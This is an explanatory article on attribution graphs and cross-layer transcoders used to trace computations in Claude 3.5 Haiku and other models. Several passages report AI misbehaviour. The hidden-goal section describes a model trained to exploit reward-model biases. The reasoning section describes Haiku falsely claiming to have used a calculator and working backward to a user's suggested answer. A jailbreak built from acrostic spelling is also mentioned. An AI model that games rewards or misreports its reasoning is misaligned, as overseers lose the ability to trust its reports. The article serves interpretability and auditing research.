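Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all its decoder vectors. The researchers choose the constants λ and c. The tanh function rises almost linearly from zero and then levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds about λ to the penalty however strong it becomes. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features, and it discourages strong activations less than the penalty on total activation in early SAEs. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ serves the same purpose as fixing decoder columns to length one in an SAE.

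Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for a small 18-layer research model, which they call 18L, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model. The CLTs had between 300,000 and 10 million features across all layers for 18L, and between 300,000 and 30 million for Haiku. They trained the largest CLT on about 3 billion tokens for 18L and about 16 billion for Haiku.

The extra decoders give a CLT many more decoder parameters than a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. The ratio is roughly half the model's number of layers, or about nine for an 18-layer model. The researchers estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours. They thought the simpler graphs justified the extra compute, but also said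 that the remaining steps would work with per-layer transcoders or even plain neurons.

### Rewriting the model for one prompt

The researchers build what they call the replacement model by substituting a trained CLT for the original model's MLP layers. At each layer, they compute the feature activations from the residual stream and overwrite the MLP's output with ŷ(ℓ), while attention runs as usual. Errors accumulate because a mistake at one layer changes the input to the next, and the CLT was not trained on these altered inputs. Even with the largest CLT for 18L, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts.

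A graph made from a model that often gives a different answer would explain little. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt. They run the original model on that prompt, record what happens inside it, and then make three changes to the replacement model:

- At every layer and token position, they calculate the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate, y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ), and add it back as a constant.
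- They fix the attention patterns, meaning the weights with which each head draws on earlier positions, at the values from the original run.
- They also fix the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream when it rescales it.

On the chosen prompt, the local replacement model now exactly matches the original model's internal activations and output. The error terms guarantee this regardless of the CLT's quality, so the match is no evidence that the CLT's features do what the model's neurons do. The researchers compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and departs from it further away.

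Freezing these values also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, because every step between them is now linear. The residual stream only adds things together, and normalisation divides by a fixed number. An attention head multiplies the stream at an earlier position by a matrix, called the OV matrix, scales the result by the attention weight and adds it at the current position. The attention weight normally depends on the stream, but here it is constant. The original MLP neurons are no longer on the path, because CLT features have replaced them and the error terms are fixed.

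The only operations left between the earlier feature and the later one are addition and multiplication by constants, so if the earlier feature's activation doubles, its direct contribution to the later feature's preactivation doubles too. The preactivation is the number the encoder produces before JumpReLU applies its threshold, which is the only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model. A chain of features is therefore nonlinear as a whole, even though each link in it is linear.

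Without this linearity, a researcher would have to divide the credit for a nonlinear result among several interacting causes, with no agreed way to do it. But the linearity also means that the graph can show what an attention head carried from one position to another, but not why the head attended to the first position.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of node. Embedding nodes represent the tokens of the prompt. Each feature node represents one feature at one token position, so a feature can appear several times in a graph. Each error node represents the part of an MLP's output, at one layer and position, that the CLT failed to reconstruct. Output nodes represent candidate next tokens. Ameisen and colleagues add the most probable tokens until these cover 95% of the probability, up to a limit of ten. In the cases they studied, they usually needed fewer than three.

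The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s on this prompt and w(s→t) is the virtual weight between the two. The weight is "virtual" because no single number stored in the model corresponds to it. The simplest route from s to t runs straight along the residual stream. For that route, the virtual weight is the dot product of t's encoder vector with the sum of the decoder vectors that s has for its own layer and every later layer before t's.

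The output of s can also reach t through attention heads. Suppose s is active on an early word and t on the last token of the prompt, and a head that reads for the last token gives the early word an attention weight of 0.6. The route through this head contributes

0.6 × (t's encoder vector · OV matrix × s's decoder vector)

to the virtual weight. Routes through several heads in a row multiply by one attention weight and one OV matrix for each. The full virtual weight is the sum over every route that does not pass through another CLT feature. If s affects t by activating a third feature in between, the graph shows this as two edges.

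Outgoing edges from embedding and error nodes work the same way, with the token's embedding or the error itself in place of the feature's scaled decoder vector. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the method does not explain what produced the error, so any path traced back to an error node stops there.

For each target node, the researchers run a single backward pass through the model, the procedure that training uses to compute gradients, with the nonlinear parts held constant. This gives the virtual weights for all the edges from earlier nodes to that target at once. The computation needed for a graph therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features on the prompt. For long prompts, the researchers can start at the output and calculate edges only for the nodes that turn out to matter most.

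Because everything between features is linear, the edges into a feature add up to its preactivation. Take an invented target feature t with three inputs. Feature p has an activation of 2 and a virtual weight of 0.5, feature q has an activation of 1 and a virtual weight of −0.3, and an error node contributes 0.4. The preactivation of t is then

(2 × 0.5) + (1 × −0.3) + 0.4 = 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.1

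If the threshold of t is 0.8, t is active with a strength of 1.1. Without the error node, the sum would be 0.7 and t would be off, so a moderate error can determine whether a feature appears in the graph.

### Influence and pruning

A direct edge measures only one step, but a node's importance for the output depends on every path from it to the output. Ameisen and colleagues measure this in two stages. They first take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide it by the total for the target node, so the shares of a node's inputs add up to 1. In the invented example, the absolute values 1.0, 0.3 and 0.4 add up to 1.7, which gives shares of about 59% for p, 18% for q and 24% for the error node. Roughly a quarter of the influence on t is therefore unexplained. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so feature q has an 18% share even though it made t weaker.

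The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it. Suppose that the output node gets 70% of its input from t and the other 30% directly from p. Then the influence of each node on the output, over all paths, is:

| Node | Direct path | Path through t | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.30 | 0.70 × 0.59 = 0.41 | 0.71 |
| t | 0.70 | none | 0.70 |
| Error node | none | 0.70 × 0.24 = 0.16 | 0.16 |
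| q | none | 0.70 × 0.18 = 0.12 | 0.12 |

A real graph has far too many paths to list, but matrix algebra adds them all up. Let A now be the matrix of normalised shares, with one row for each target and one column for each source. Then A² contains the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The matrix of total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

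where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because the graph only runs forward through the model, so no path can return to its starting point. If there are several output nodes, a node's final score is the average of its influence on each, weighted by the probabilities of the output tokens.

The researchers use these scores to prune the graph, because roughly a hundred features are active at each token position and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. They rank the nodes by score and keep the highest ones, which together account for about 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's own score, and keep the highest-scoring edges, which account for about 98% of the total. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

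The researchers set the two thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary, but it considerably affects the size of the graph a reader sees. For a prompt about a fictional "International Advanced Security Group", the 80% threshold left 55 nodes, and a 95% threshold left 236.

### Why each graph covers one prompt

The part of a virtual weight that runs along the residual stream does not depend on the prompt, so a researcher could in principle calculate all such weights once and get a wiring diagram of the whole model. This would be closer to the general account that Dunefsky and colleagues wanted from transcoders. The difficulty is interference. Millions of features share the same stream, so almost any two have some virtual weight between them, including pairs that are never active together and whose connections therefore have no effect on what the model does.

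Ameisen and colleagues looked at one feature of 18L that promotes the names of games, and found that many of its strongest connections had no clear relation to games. They then rescaled each weight V between a source i and a target j by how strongly the two are active together on ordinary text:

rescaled weight = V × (average of aᵢ × aⱼ) / (average of aⱼ)

After rescaling, many more of the top connections made sense. But some connections with extremely small virtual weights also moved to the top, so the new ranking depended heavily on which features tend to be active together and less on the weights themselves. Rescaling also handles inhibition badly, because two features are seldom active together if one reliably suppresses the other. The researchers therefore did most of their analysis on graphs of single prompts.

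### An acronym traced through its graph

The paper's main worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names an organisation the researchers made up. 18L completed the acronym with "DAG" with 99% probability. Its vocabulary marks capital letters with a separate token, so the token it predicted was "dag".

To make the graph readable, the researchers labelled its features by looking at the texts on which each one fired, the tokens it directly promoted, and its neighbours in the graph. They found labels written by people more reliable than automatic ones. Features in early layers were often easy to label. For example, one fired on "digital" and related words such as "digitize". Features in late layers often promoted one particular token, and the researchers began their labels with "say".

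The "say DAG" feature fired on tokens that come just before the letters "dag", as in the Dutch surname Mesdag and the coating Aquadag. It therefore represents a token the model is about to produce and is not specific to acronyms. Features in middle layers were harder to label. One fired at the start of various acronyms whose second letter was D, so the researchers called it "say _D".

Many features in a graph have nearly the same role. On one prompt, for example, three features fired on the word "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered there, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues combine such features into a supernode and treat it as one unit.

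The researchers form these groups by hand because no automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. The groups therefore reflect their view of what matters on a prompt. For example, in a graph for a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "Michael Jordan" supernode included a feature that fired more strongly on the word "synergy".

Once the researchers had grouped the features, the acronym graph showed three main paths to the output, starting at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Attention heads carry information from each word to the last position in the prompt, where it activates features that promote D as the first letter, A as the second and G as the third. The features for D and A also feed a "say DA_" group. All of these lead to the "say DAG" feature and to the output. Each word's features also have a direct edge to the output, through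 attention heads alone. Other active features respond to an unfinished acronym that already has its N.

The word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect it mattered mainly by affecting where the attention heads attended, which the graph leaves out because the attention patterns are frozen.

The paper's simplified diagram omits an error node and an inhibitory edge that appear in the full interactive graph. In that graph, the strongest input to one of the "say DA_" features is a "digital" feature, with an edge of 0.098, followed by an "analytics" feature at 0.083 and the error node at 0.071. The largest edge into the "say DAG" feature is negative, at −0.153, and comes from a feature that fires on an "n" at the start of a word. The largest positive edge is 0.068.

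### Testing a graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which may not work the same way as the original model. To test whether it does, the researchers change features in the original model and compare the results with the graph's predictions.

A feature's effect is harder to test when the feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and an experimenter runs the model and adds a change along the feature's decoder vector at both layers. The change at layer 2 may already alter what layer 3 computes, so the experiment may count part of the effect twice. Over many layers, the exaggeration could become large.

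Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with what they call constrained patching. They run the original model on the prompt and record the output of every MLP. They then choose a last layer for the intervention and run the model again, replacing each MLP output up to and including that layer with the recorded value plus the intended change in what the feature writes there. After that layer, the MLPs run normally and can respond to the change. The attention patterns stay at their recorded values throughout.

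To suppress a supernode, the researchers usually reverse the sign of its features' activations. Setting the features to zero often changed the output too little, and they suspect this is because their interventions capture only part of a mechanism. For a feature with activation a, the reversal adds −2a times the feature's decoder vector to each MLP output in the chosen range.

When they suppressed the "Group" supernode in this way, the probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%. The most likely output became "ADA", at 85%, followed by "DAM" and "DAN". These acronyms still contain D and A but not G, as expected from the graph. Suppressing the features for each word weakened the matching letter features, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" group.

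The effect was less clear for the "say _A" supernode. Reversing it barely changed the output, but pushing it to negative five times its original strength did change it. The researchers point out that much of this supernode's influence runs through the "say DA_" supernode, and that it contains only one feature, whereas the one for D contains six.

The graph also predicts where in the model an intervention should work. The "Analytics" features influence the output mostly through features in layer 13 and later. If the patched range includes those layers, the researchers fix their MLP outputs in advance, so the later features cannot pass on the change. As predicted, suppressing "Analytics" was most effective when the range ended before layer 13.

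Some of these results were nearly certain from the start. With the attention patterns frozen, a direct edge is a linear effect through fixed weights, so suppressing one feature will almost always change the next as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say the real test is what happens further downstream. The switch from "DAG" to "ADA" is therefore better evidence than the weakening of the letter features. The team also tried different ranges of layers for each supernode and reported the one that most reduced the probability of the original answer, which makes a confirmation more likely.

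Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free software that produces attribution graphs for popular open models. Participants in the company's fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research. The library, *circuit-tracer*, works with models that already have per-layer or cross-layer transcoders. It calculates the graph, displays it in a web browser, and lets the user test it by setting features to any value. Neuronpedia hosts an online version of the viewer.

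## March 2025: what the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic published its method together with a paper of case studies, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The case studies trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to particular prompts, mostly using the CLT with 30 million features.

The researchers selected the published cases from their successes. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published examples "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context, but not necessarily in others. The evidence about Haiku itself comes from interventions, and the researchers give most weight to changes in its output. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the interventions' effects.

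### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised the answer during training. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Both groups then promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut, a direct positive connection from the Dallas features to the Austin features.

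Suppressing the Dallas features made Haiku output other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it output something other than a capital. The researchers also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to identify the features that represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku output "Sacramento".

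The swap shows that Haiku's answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state, but not how much of the original answer came through that step rather than through the shortcut. The graph is the only evidence for the shortcut.

Later studies found the same intermediate step. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an automated procedure for labelling and grouping the features in a graph. It found a group for the state, the intermediate step, in 97 of 100 questions about state capitals. Suppressing this group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its strength raised that probability, even on questions the model had first answered wrongly.

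*ADAG* (2026) reports less clear-cut results for Llama 3.1 8B. Steering a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%, but "Austin" was still the most likely answer. Steering most other clusters left the probability at about 96%, and many of the clusters with little effect had labels about other states.

*MicroLens* (2026) reports a test on Gemma 3 4B with a tool that reads activations as words. At the last token of the Dallas prompt, "Texas" became readable at layer 23 and "Austin" only at layer 26, the order two-step recall would require. Swapping the Texas and California directions at the word "Dallas" again produced "Sacramento".

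### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because the model produces one word at a time, they expected to find that it chose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

Much of the path to "rabbit" ran through the line break. Features on the word "it" represented the sound of the rhyme and activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. These features then fed "say rabbit" features at the end of that line.

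When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also suppressed both candidate words and added a "green" feature from another poem, testing this at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70% of cases.

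These interventions show that features at the line break can control the rhyming word and the words before it. It is less certain how often Haiku plans this way, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The CLT may have lacked the right features for the other half, or Haiku may not have planned those lines.

Other groups looked for the same mechanism in open models, with mixed results. Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma 2 2B completed the same kind of poem by improvising. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, concluded that even models with 1 billion parameters plan. They took the difference between the average activations for two rhymes and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. Adding it at the last word changed the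 rhyme of the second line in all 23 models they tested, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Steering at the last word may only replace the sound that the model looks up later, so it is weaker evidence of a plan than steering at the line break. But Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in the second line led towards its rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. Every model filled in the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words already favoured it.

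Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word and to write a context that suits it. They used transcoder graphs to study Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest model met the standard over short distances. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" led it to write "an" rather than "a".

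Couplets gave weaker results. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the second line end with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. However, the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. In the graphs, the models wrote most of the second line with little planning, and attention heads retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line only near the end of the second.

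A model may also store a rhyme at the line break without using it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that linear probes could read the coming rhyme there in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested. They replaced the activation at the line break with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters or Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion. These models relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

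*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested the line-break experiment most directly, using open CLTs on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. With one CLT for Gemma 2 2B, injecting a rhyme word at the line break made that word the first in the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not redirect the rhyme at the end of the line. Jacopin then replaced the model's entire activation at the line break with the activation from another poem, without using a transcoder. The new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement.

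Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Haiku result generalises, not as a refutation. Haiku is much larger, and the open CLTs have far fewer features. Model size does not explain everything, though, since Gemma 2 9B appears to use the line break and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model does not. Outside researchers cannot repeat the original experiment because both Haiku and its CLT are proprietary.

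### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku correctly completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. To see what its features do on such problems, the researchers gave it all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones made each feature fire.

The graph for 36 + 59 has parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path computes the last digit. Its features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95.

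The feature for the pair works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Such entries are necessary because a feature adds up its inputs before applying its threshold. Suppose one feature read two digits directly and had to fire only when their sum was 5. Its combined input for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would equal its combined input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums contain the same digits in the same places. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both activated the feature, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 would also activate it, even though neither equals 5. An intermediate feature for each pair of digits avoids this problem.

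Suppressing the "ends in 6" features made Haiku confidently answer 98. The tens digit was still correct, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as though Haiku had used the remaining digit twice. If so, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The interventions support the idea that Haiku computes size and last digit on separate paths, but they don't show a simple rule for what happens when one digit is missing.

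The feature for 6 and 9 also fired in text with no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku had to predict the year 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Haiku reuses the same step in different settings. How it recognises that a citation calls for addition remains unexplained.

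A month earlier, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) had given a different account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, based on three mid-sized models. They found that the models represent numbers along a helix, which can encode both a number's size and its position in a repeating cycle. They proposed that a model adds two numbers by combining their helices into the helix for the sum, and interventions supported this account too. The two accounts may be compatible, since a cycle of ten would track the last digit. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether Haiku's addition features share an underlying geometry.

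### Familiar names and invented answers

Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, it apologises and replies that it can find no record of him. The graphs suggest that Haiku declines to answer by default. Features for the chat format activate "can't answer" features on any question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that activation. When a name is familiar, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features.

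Turning up the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, and sometimes chess. Turning down the "known answer" features on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". These results show that the features affect whether Haiku answers. But activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

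They used the same circuit to explain a hallucination that occurred without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. They propose that recognising Karpathy's name turned off Haiku's default of declining, although it could not recall a paper by him. The intervention supports this for the Karpathy question, but it does not show how many other hallucinations arise the same way.

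A small follow-up in the August 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* complicates the link between such features and knowledge. Haiku can normally simplify the square root of 27, but it said it did not know when told to act as a preschool student. In the graph, features for role-playing as a child boosted "I don't know" features. A feature for hard problems also contributed. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschool character answered, and turning it up made a refusal more likely. Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

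### Reasoning that does not match the computation

Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, which is called chain of thought. The written steps may not match the internal ones. For example, after adding 36 and 59, Haiku wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but Haiku's graph showed a different one.

The researchers compared three cases in which Haiku had to calculate something as part of a longer problem. In the first, it needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph contained a path for computing the square root of 64. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The third case used the same problem, but the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The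 next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku worked backwards, divided 4 by 5 and gave the cosine as 0.8.

Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved Haiku away from 0.8, so these features helped produce that number. The researchers also changed the suggested answer, a test that requires no access to the model's internals. In the cosine problem, the written reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested. In the square-root problem, Haiku always computed 8 for the square root of 64 and reached the correct final answer, sometimes after expressing doubt.

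The main evidence in the calculator case is a missing path in an incomplete graph. Lindsey and colleagues accept that Haiku may have done some calculation they could not see, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines. The graph for the suggested answer also does not explain why Haiku attended to the suggestion, because the method takes attention patterns as given. The researchers chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they might find, so the cases do not test whether the method can find unfaithful reasoning without such a lead.

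### A model with a hidden goal

The last case concerned a different model, which Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others at Anthropic had trained to have a hidden goal. They trained it on invented documents about biases in reward models, which developers often use to score a language model's answers during training. One such bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. It then began to exploit others, which suggests that it had learned a general strategy of giving answers that reward models score highly.

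Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features for this model on ordinary training text and the invented documents, but not on chat data or examples of the biased behaviour. One feature fired on descriptions of the biases. It also fired on all 100 short prompts in chat format, whatever their subject, but on only one of them when the format was removed. In the graphs, features for the chat format and for AI fed into this feature and several related ones. The researchers inferred that training had tied the goal to the model's role as an assistant.

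Interventions on this group of features changed what the model wrote:

| Behaviour | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it had just written | about 48% | about 12% |
| Urging a user who asked about law schools to call the emergency number | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the same user to vote | 56% | 0% |
| Best ingredient for a soup, in one word | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

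The percentages for the law-school question come from 50 sampled continuations. The model was never directly trained to add the verse or recommend the emergency number, so these results link the features to a strategy that extended beyond the rewarded behaviours. The model had been trained on the chocolate bias, and the graph for that bias had stronger paths from ordinary recipe features. Training seems to have created a fixed habit as well as the general strategy.

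The researchers already knew the goal, which the training data had described explicitly. They warn that their method would very likely miss important computation in a safety audit, so failing to find a hidden goal would be only modest evidence that there is none.

### The remaining studies

The paper's four other studies cover languages, medicine, refusals and a jailbreak. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, Haiku used largely the same features for the concepts and separate ones for the output language. The researchers could independently change the operation (finding an opposite), the word and the language. Given a pregnant patient's symptoms, Haiku activated features for pre-eclampsia, which the prompt never named, and suppressing them changed which symptom it suggested asking about next. When Haiku refused requests, features for specific dangers fed into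 general "harmful request" features. The researchers think this connection formed during finetuning. When a jailbreak spelled "bomb" with the first letters of four other words, the graph showed Haiku assembling the word piece by piece without first representing its meaning. The researchers could make it refuse immediately by activating a "make a bomb" feature.

The language study also found that translations of the same text activate many of the same features. Anthropic's September 2025 *Circuits Updates* reports that this overlap grows with the length of the text. To check whether meaningless activations caused the increase, the team compared the first and last sentences of English and French paragraphs. In matching paragraphs, the last sentences shared more features than the first, while in unrelated paragraphs they shared fewer. This suggests that the model builds a fuller representation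 of a text's meaning as it processes more of the text.

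## April 2025 to 2026: how far attribution graphs can be trusted

The Haiku case studies rely on graphs of a local replacement model, so they can be trusted only as far as that model resembles Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues measured the resemblance in their March 2025 paper, mostly on the smaller model 18L, with mixed results. Over the following year, researchers inside and outside Anthropic looked for the causes of the mismatch and proposed fixes.

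The best-known figure is that researchers got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on about a quarter of prompts. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because researchers can be satisfied with a graph that gives a wrong explanation.

### How closely the replacement matches the model

In the strictest test, which adds no error terms, 18L's replacement model matched the original model's top prediction on half of the prompts. The researchers used only prompts that 18L completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text could be higher or lower. The test is stricter than an attribution graph requires, because a single mistake anywhere in the computation can change the output.

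Reconstruction error measures how far the CLT's estimates are from the true MLP outputs, with 0% being a perfect match. It was about 11.5% for 18L, with an average of 88 features active per token, and 21.7% for Haiku, with an average of 235. The graphs behind the most striking claims came from the Haiku CLT, which was less accurate even though it had three times as many features in total.

A CLT could copy the outputs well and still work differently from the model. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues took the graphs for 20 prompts, switched off each feature in turn, and recorded how much later features changed in the original model. They then compared these changes with the graphs' influence scores. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely, averaged 0.72. Influence scores have no sign, so this result does not show whether the graphs correctly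 identified which features strengthen later ones and which suppress them. Some of the agreement is also built in, because direct effects nearly always match when attention is frozen.

A broader test compared how both models responded to the same small change in their activations. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a similarity of 0.8, even perfect scaling would leave an error of 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, so almost all of the disagreement at that layer is in direction rather than size.

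Over further layers, the predicted direction gradually became less accurate, and the predicted size became badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that much of the error in size comes from freezing normalisation, which rescales the residual stream at every layer in the original model. A graph therefore predicts the effects of a change fairly well over the next few steps but poorly many layers later.

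The interventions in the case studies went better than these scores suggest, partly because they were a less demanding test. Researchers usually changed a whole group of features, chose the layer range with the largest effect, and checked only whether the output moved in the expected direction. A fully faithful graph would predict the effect of any feature at any layer on any other feature.

### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders compared

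Ameisen and colleagues gave three figures for the advantage of CLTs over per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features for 18L. All three come from single example graphs:

| Measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | One completed with "telephone" |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | The same "telephone" prompt |

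The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that a reader can trace back to the prompt. If every node gets a fifth of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.80 for paths of any length, but the traceable share is 0.64 (0.8²) for two-step paths and 0.41 (0.8⁴) for four-step paths. Shorter paths can therefore raise the replacement score a lot while completeness hardly changes.

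The researchers also averaged both scores over 260 prompts. Again, switching to CLTs improved the scores most, while adding features brought diminishing returns.

CLTs did not clearly outperform per-layer transcoders in the perturbation test. Per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error one layer after the change, although errors then built up slightly faster in the largest ones. For the same amount of training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) reports that the two designs behaved very similarly in an image model. Both stayed close to the original when they replaced late layers but degraded when they replaced every layer at every position.

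### Steps that a cross-layer feature can skip

The main benefit of a CLT is a simpler graph, but the simplification can remove real steps. In the per-layer graph for the Zagreb prompt, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph did not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful here.

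*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), a research post that also became a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests the problem on a model whose workings are known. The team set the weights of a two-layer network by hand. Its four inputs a, b, c and d are each +1 or −1, and it has to detect when a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

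e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f equals 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 if a and b are equal. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which equals 1 only if both pairs differ.

The team trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features formed a lookup table: four each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is true, and the other four each detected a pair whose two values matched. These features wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. A graph built from this CLT would show one step from input to answer, even though removing the second-layer neuron from the real network destroys the answer.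 A per-layer transcoder kept both steps.

The CLT's sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because it depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector. A feature that writes to four layers with a decoder of length 1 for each has a joint length of √4, or 2, whereas four separate features would have a total length of 4. Once the tanh in the penalty levels off, additional decoders for an active feature add almost nothing to it. Training therefore favours early features that write to many layers over new features in later layers.

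Readers of the post questioned how much the toy result matters. One noted that a single layer could compute the same function, and another wanted to see inputs on which the CLT's output is wrong. The team answered that two circuits can give the same output on every input and still compute it in different steps, and that researchers use a CLT to learn the steps. The difference matters less to someone who only needs to predict behaviour on new inputs.

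The team also found signs of the shortcut in language models. In CLTs for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while matched per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In CLT graphs for several dozen Gemma 2 2B prompts, nearly all of the contribution to the output came from the first two layers, whereas in the per-layer graphs, each layer's contribution grew steadily with depth.

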